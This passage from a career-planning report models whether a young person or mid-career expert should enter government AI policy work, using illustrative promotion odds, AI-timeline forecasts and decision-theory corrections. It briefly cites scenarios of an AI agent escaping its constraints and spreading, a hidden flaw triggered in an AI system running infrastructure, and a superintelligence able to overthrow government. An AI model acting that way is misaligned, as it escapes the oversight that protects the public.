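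The chances of reaching each rank are also the easiest main inputs to improve. The 24-year-old can ask former staffers and officials how many people from their entry year reached a committee or a senior post, and how long it took. A few hours of this would probably reduce the estimate's error more than the same time spent reading forecasts.

### Starting in the middle rank

Someone with ten years' experience in AI or a related field can often skip the junior rank. *Congressional staffing* describes people who first get a higher degree, work in a relevant industry or serve elsewhere in government, and then join a congressional staff in a more senior post. Julie Chon spent six years in finance before moving into policy and joining the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. After the 2008 financial crisis, she helped develop the positions of Senator Dodd, the reform bill's sponsor, and picked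 two outside experts to brief senators and staff. Their presentations added to the case for strict rules on derivatives, which became an important part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act.

The next table repeats the first estimate for such a person, again with illustrative chances and nobody leaving.

| Transformative AI arrives | Middle | Senior | Top | Expected influence | Newcomer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
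| Before 2029 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 2029–2032 | 65% | 30% | 5% | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| 2033–2036 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| After 2036 | 35% | 45% | 20% | 10.5 | 8.4 |

The mid-career entrant has three times the newcomer's influence before 2029 but only 25% more after 2036, so the value of their career depends less on AI arriving late. With Kokotajlo's older forecast, the late tail supplies 38% of the career's value for the mid-career entrant and 53% for the newcomer. Adding Levin's leverage lowers those shares to 12% and 22%.

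| Break-even value | Newcomer | Mid-career entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, older | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Kokotajlo, older, with leverage | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Ord | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Ord, with leverage | 3.8 | 6.4 |

The highest of the newcomer's four values is 2.7 times the lowest, compared with 1.8 times for the mid-career entrant. The November forecasts also reduce the mid-career entrant's value less, putting it at 4.4–5.4, roughly twice the newcomer's 2.0–2.8. Under the expert panel's forecast, the mid-career entrant's value is only about 30% higher than the newcomer's.

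These chances are probably too optimistic in the same way as the newcomer's. A mid-career entrant who stays in the middle rank and never leaves is worth 3 under every forecast, with or without leverage. If mid-career entrants are never promoted but leave at the rates in the revised newcomer table, the value falls to 2.2 under Kokotajlo's older forecast, still more than the ordinary newcomer's 1.4.

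But an experienced person usually gives up more to enter government. If their present job is worth 6, government is the better choice in three of the four cells, all except Kokotajlo's forecast with leverage. The same is true for a newcomer whose alternative is worth 3. Mid-career entry is therefore a clear improvement only for people whose experience counts for more in government than outside it, such as an engineer who can test AI models but has no say over what their company does with the results.

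Some specialists may be able to wait outside government until it needs them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues for ways to bring in technical experts quickly during an AI-related national security crisis, because permanent hiring is often slow and rigid. It describes such a crisis as plausible within two to five years. Its examples include an AI agent escaping its constraints and spreading, and someone triggering a hidden flaw in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure.

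Suppose a specialist's outside job is worth 1.5, and they have a 20% chance of working in government at the senior rank when transformative AI arrives (both figures are invented). The outside career is then worth 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.0, twice what the job is worth alone. This route into government works only if the government prepares in advance to recruit such people and the specialist is well enough known in Washington for someone to call.

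## Linked inputs, the option to change course, and unreliable numbers

The full estimate multiplies arrival probabilities, promotion chances and influence figures as if they were independent. It also assumes that the 24-year-old picks a career in January 2027 and never changes course. Both assumptions are false, and correcting either can reverse the result when it is close.

### When fast AI progress also changes careers

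If AI becomes a leading concern of government within a few years, departments will need people who understand it and may promote them early. New agencies also create senior posts that nobody has spent 20 years working towards. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and then became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance, if nothing slows development, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. On that forecast, superintelligence may arrive in the same years that expertise in AI helps people reach senior posts early.

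Christiano entered government with a record that no 24-year-old has. *The US AI policy landscape* advises people early in their careers not to specialise narrowly in AI if that means missing out on networks and tacit knowledge. So any link between AI progress and promotion is probably stronger for mid-career experts than for newcomers.

This example, calculated for this report from invented inputs, shows how such a link affects the total. Transformative AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and promotion is equally likely to be slow or quick. Quick promotion puts the person one rank higher when transformative AI arrives.

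| Influence at arrival | Slow promotion | Quick promotion |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives early | 1 | 3 |
| AI arrives late | 3 | 9 |

If promotion speed has nothing to do with the timeline, all four cells are equally likely and the career is worth 4.0. Now suppose that quick promotion has an 80% chance if AI arrives early and a 20% chance if it arrives late:

0.5 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3) = 3.4

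Linking promotion speed to AI timing lowers the government career's value by 15%, even though the person is promoted quickly just as often overall. A quick promotion adds 2 units of influence if AI arrives early and 6 if it arrives late, and the link makes quick promotions more common in the early case and less common in the late one. The drop is large enough that a think-tank job worth 3.5 becomes the better choice, whereas the government career would be better without the link.

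Fast AI progress might instead create extra promotions without taking any from the late scenario. With an 80% chance of quick promotion in the early scenario and 50% in the late one, the career is worth 4.3. The modeler therefore needs to know whether the overall chance of promotion goes up, as well as whether promotion and timelines are linked. The result also depends on leverage. If work counts three times as much when AI arrives early, a quick promotion is worth 6 in both scenarios, and moving promotions between them changes nothing.

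Influence may depend on the timeline too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the risk of a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the challenges of very rapid AI progress. Even without a takeover, a fast transition could leave most decisions to a few senior officials and company heads. If this halves the influence of everyone below them, the government career in the linked example falls from 3.4 to 2.75. If a think-tank job worth 3 loses influence in the same way, it falls to 2.25 and government's lead grows slightly. If the think tank keeps its influence because it also advises the companies, its job now has the higher value.

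The formula can stay the same if H(r, t) means the chance of holding a rank in period t given that transformative AI arrives in that period, and I(r) can take a different value in each period. The modeler then fills in every input for one scenario at a time, instead of first averaging each input across all scenarios. The essay *Planning 80,000 hours at the plausible end of the world* compares two plans this way. A sprint is worth 5 if timelines are short, and building up the field is worth 50 if they are of medium length. The sprint is the better bet only for someone at least about 91% confident in short timelines, which matches 50 ÷ 55 if each plan is worth nothing in the other scenario (own arithmetic). The payoffs are made up, according to the essay, and the result depends heavily on them. With 15 in place of 50, the required confidence falls to 75%.

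Using separate promotion chances and influence figures for each of four periods requires several times as many guesses as using one set throughout. It is probably worth modeling only the links that could change the choice.

### Influence that comes in windows

A summer 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that most of a policy career's impact may come from a handful of windows that nobody can reliably predict, rather than building steadily. Under ordinary planning, a person might earn two points of impact a year for 30 years or more, so it makes sense to spend the early years on credentials. According to the post, AI policy is likely to look more like March 2020, when COVID-19 suddenly made years of pandemic planning matter. Some of the most influential people then had written the plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly.

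Unpredictable windows do not by themselves change an expected value. If a window worth 20 points has a 10% chance of opening each year, it adds an average of 2 points a year, the same as the steady career (own arithmetic). The post's advice depends on two further claims. The first is that the next one to four years are especially critical, which concerns timelines and leverage. The second is that a person's position and speed during a window count for more than rank, which would make the influence ratio much lower during windows.

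For the second claim, the post's author reports having seen many people go from knowing very little to being a top expert in some niche, and contributing significantly to policy, within 12 months. This could plausibly happen because many questions in AI policy are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and some are narrow enough for one person to read nearly everything about them in a few months.

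But these are successes, and the post doesn't say how many people tried. Twenty successes among 40 attempts would be much more encouraging than 20 among 1,000. People who fail also tend not to describe it publicly. One who did had left a job in 2017, studied machine learning for a year, applied to several AI safety organisations and received no offers. Competition has grown since. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reported that applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had risen about 20-fold in three years, and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. Both examples come from research, not policy, but they suggest that the fast risers are a small minority.

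Suppose that a newcomer who succeeds gains the influence of a senior official, scored at 9, within a year, and that one who fails stays at 1 (invented inputs). Expected influence is then 1 + 8q, where q is the chance of success. It matches a think-tank job worth 3 only if q is 25%. If q is 5%, expected influence is 1.4. The examples of fast rises show little more than that q is above zero.

The post recommends studying what fast risers actually did each week, while remembering that what worked for them may not work for someone else. It also recommends running many small experiments and planning only a few months ahead, because a proposal that officials ignored in March may succeed in August. This approach suits a think tank better than a federal department, where security clearances can slow hiring. Reviewing a plan every few months takes little effort anywhere, but changing jobs that often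 would use up the reputation and contacts that let someone act when an opportunity arises.

### What a planned review is worth

The full estimate is 3.8 for a newcomer who keeps rising and 1.4 for an ordinary one. A few years in government should give people a better idea of which they are. On the podcast SuperDataScience, Benjamin Todd recommends preparing for this with a plan A, nearby alternatives as plan B, and a plan Z in case everything goes wrong.

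Suppose the 24-year-old has a 20% chance of being a fast riser and an 80% chance of being ordinary, and could take a think-tank job worth 2. In January 2029, they stay in government if they are a fast riser and move to the think tank if they are not. I calculated the table from invented inputs, assuming that two years are enough to tell the difference.

| Plan | Highest November forecast | Kokotajlo, older | Ord |
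|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank throughout | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Government, no review | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Government, review in January 2029 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Under Kokotajlo's older forecast, the review turns a narrow loss for government into a narrow win. A model that treats the career as a single irreversible choice leaves out this effect. The review adds least under the highest November forecast, because under that forecast there is a 76% chance that transformative AI arrives before anyone can act on what they have learned.

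If recognising a fast riser takes until January 2033, the plan is worth just under 2.0 with Kokotajlo's older forecast, and most of the gain is lost. Expecting to recognise one within two years is optimistic for a federal department, where almost everyone is still junior at that point. A congressional office may give clearer signals because staff there change jobs quickly.

People can also change course as they learn more about AI, but Lawsen argued in the 2023 exchange about PhDs that it is easier to adjust to longer timelines than to shorter ones. Someone who learns that AI is further away than they thought still has time for a slower plan, while someone who thought it was further away than it is may not find out until it arrives. Lawsen took this as a reason to act as if timelines were somewhat shorter than one's best guess, though it is also easier to leave a PhD than to get into one.

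The original 3.8 estimate can be used to gauge the effect roughly. One option is to start in government now, and the other is to spend two years at a think tank worth 3 and then enter government. With Kokotajlo's older forecast and no new information, starting now is worth 3.8 and waiting is worth 3.55. Suppose instead that in January 2029 the person learns whether AI will arrive before 2033, and spends the four years until 2033 at the think tank if it will. Starting now is then worth 4.05 and waiting 4.0 (own arithmetic, with invented inputs). The news is worth about twice as much to the person who waited. Real news is never this clear, so the true effect is smaller, but it still weakens the case for rushing into a slow career.

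### Failed attempts and when to stop

MacKinlay (2025), in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, models a different kind of change. Alice, a software engineer in her mid-30s, takes up to six months of unpaid leave to apply for AI safety jobs. Openings appear at random, each application has the same chance of success, and Alice returns to her old job if the six months run out. The value of the attempt is:

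value = T × (n × p × B − c)

T is the expected length of the search, with later months discounted. Alice makes n applications a year, each with a chance p of success. B is the value today of everything Alice gains from the new job, and c is the yearly cost of searching. c includes the cost of failed attempts, since Alice pays it whether or not she finds a job. Six months of failed searching costs $25,000, so c is $50,000 a year.

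The attempt breaks even when p = c ÷ (n × B). With MacKinlay's inputs, Alice's attempt breaks even although she will probably fail. Advice to try can therefore be sound even if most people who follow it get nothing, but when advisers don't publish success rates, people can't tell whether their own p is high enough.

Timelines affect the model through the discount rate, which MacKinlay suggests setting at roughly 1 divided by the number of years until AI makes the job moot. Halving that number of years halves B and doubles the chance of success Alice needs on each application (own arithmetic). The same calculation applies to the 24-year-old who might spend six months applying for congressional jobs.

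The break-even condition does not depend on the length of the leave. If every application has the same known chance of success, a search that is worth starting is worth continuing. In practice, rejections are evidence about an applicant's chances, and MacKinlay warns that the results of different applications are likely to be correlated. Suppose the chance that each application succeeds, p, is equally likely to be 5% or zero, and that Alice breaks even at 2%. Her average chance starts at 2.5%, so she should apply. After eight rejections, it has fallen just below 2%, so she should stop (own arithmetic, with invented inputs). Writing down a stopping rule beforehand protects her from continuing only because of what she has already spent.

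MacKinlay also counts the costs to the field. Alice stops donating while she searches, so the causes she supports lose $18,000 a year. Yet another application is worth making for her if she expects to gain only about $690 from it, so people like Alice may keep applying long after the field has enough applicants. How much the person hired adds depends on how applicants differ. If they are fairly similar, a larger pool improves the runner-up about as much as the person hired, whose added impact stays the same. If a few are far better than everyone else, the gap between the person hired and the runner-up grows with the pool. Nobody has measured which case holds for AI policy, so the replacement effect in a crowded field could be large or small.

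### Why the highest estimate tends to disappoint

When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimates are unbiased. This happens because the highest estimate is often the one with the largest positive error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the example of three options whose true value is zero. An analyst estimates each one with an error that has a standard deviation of 1 and is as likely to be positive as negative. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect its true value to fall 0.85 short of the estimate. A 2007 correction replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the finding that this shortfall shrinks as the true values lie further apart, since a clearly better option can rank first without being overestimated.

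A 24-year-old who estimates the value of ten careers and picks the highest should expect more disappointment than one who compares two. If all ten are equally good, the chosen career will fall short of its estimate by about 1.5 standard deviations of the estimation error on average, compared with 0.56 for two (own arithmetic).

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one would have believed without the estimate. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, illustrates this with restaurant reviews. Most people would trust 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate gets the same ranking by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 to every beer. With that formula, the three perfect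 reviews give a score of 4.0 and the 200 give 4.7 (own arithmetic).

Karnofsky criticized people who multiply several guesses and treat the product as the expected value of a donation. He argued that even when they make reductions that seem cautious, they seldom reduce the result nearly enough. The career formula also multiplies guesses, so his objection fully applies to it.

For bell-shaped errors, the adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Career estimates can be wrong by multiples, so it makes sense to apply the rule to their logarithms. For example, a prior centred on 1 with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude puts about two-thirds of careers between 0.3 and 3.2 (own arithmetic). A model then estimates a career's value at 10, with an error of one order of magnitude.

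- On a log scale, the prior is at 0 and the estimate is at 1.
- The prior's weight is 1 ÷ 0.5² = 4, and the estimate's is 1 ÷ 1² = 1.
- The weighted average is (4 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5 = 0.2.
- Converting back gives 10^0.2, or about 1.6.

The 2014 estimate of a politician's influence had a stated error of a factor of ten or more, so a tenfold error is not extreme.

The 1.6 is a median. An expected-value model should use the average, which is higher, about 2.7, because a small chance of a very large value pulls it up. The average was 1.9 before the estimate, so an estimate of 10 raised the expected value of the career by only about 40%.

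Shrinking every estimate toward the same prior by the same proportion doesn't change their ranking, but the ranking can change if less precise estimates are shrunk more. The table uses the same prior for every estimate. The calculations are this report's own, and the error sizes are invented.

| Estimate | Error, in orders of magnitude | Adjusted median | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
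| 10 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Government, 3.8 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Think tank, 3 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

At face value, the government career has a higher estimate than the think-tank job, 3.8 compared with 3. After the adjustment its estimate is lower, because it depends on promotions 10 or 20 years away, while the think-tank job is easy to observe now.

The result then depends on the prior. GiveWell admits that priors are hard to justify, because a deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities. For the 24-year-old, the comparison group might be everyone who joins the federal government or only those who join to work on AI. The prior's spread also matters. If government careers vary by a full order of magnitude instead of half an order of magnitude, the adjusted average for government rises from 2.2 to 7.3, which puts government well ahead.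 A wide prior is defensible for a career in which a few people reach very influential posts.

The lower estimate of 1.4 for an ordinary entrant already replaces optimistic promotion chances with ones closer to the base rates, which is the correction a prior is meant to make. Shrinking the estimate again for the same reason would double-count that doubt.

Some people think that after adjusting their probabilities for every doubt, they should simply choose the option with the highest expected value. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* finds this unsatisfactory because it treats a well-founded 50% and a wild guess of 50% alike. For a one-off choice between two jobs, choosing by expected value seems right, since the person has to take one of them. Hesitation is more useful when the person can wait or investigate.

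### Using numbers that are probably wrong

Published career models can contain errors as simple as a bad citation. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 calculation written with help from an AI model, now has a note in which its author says that the source of the 0.75% figure is unclear and that other numbers are probably wrong too. In a comment, the author suggests acting on comparisons from such models only if the difference is about fivefold or more.

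No comparison between government and the think tank in the full estimate reaches that fivefold threshold. With government at 3.8 and the think tank at 3, government leads by a factor of less than 1.3. A fivefold rule is sensible for deciding whether a model's results should outweigh strong evidence of personal fit, but it can't settle a choice between two jobs when the gap is smaller.

A rough model can still show what to find out first. The person in the earlier example has a 20% chance of being a fast riser and a think-tank job worth 2. If Kokotajlo's older forecast and Ord's are equally likely to be right, government is worth 2.18 without a review. Learning which forecast is right before choosing would raise the expected value of the choice to 2.24. Learning whether they are a fast riser would raise it to 2.58, a gain almost seven times as large (own arithmetic). If every influence figure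 in the model, including the think tank's, were ten times too high, both gains would shrink tenfold, but learning whether they are a fast riser would still be more useful than learning which forecast is right.
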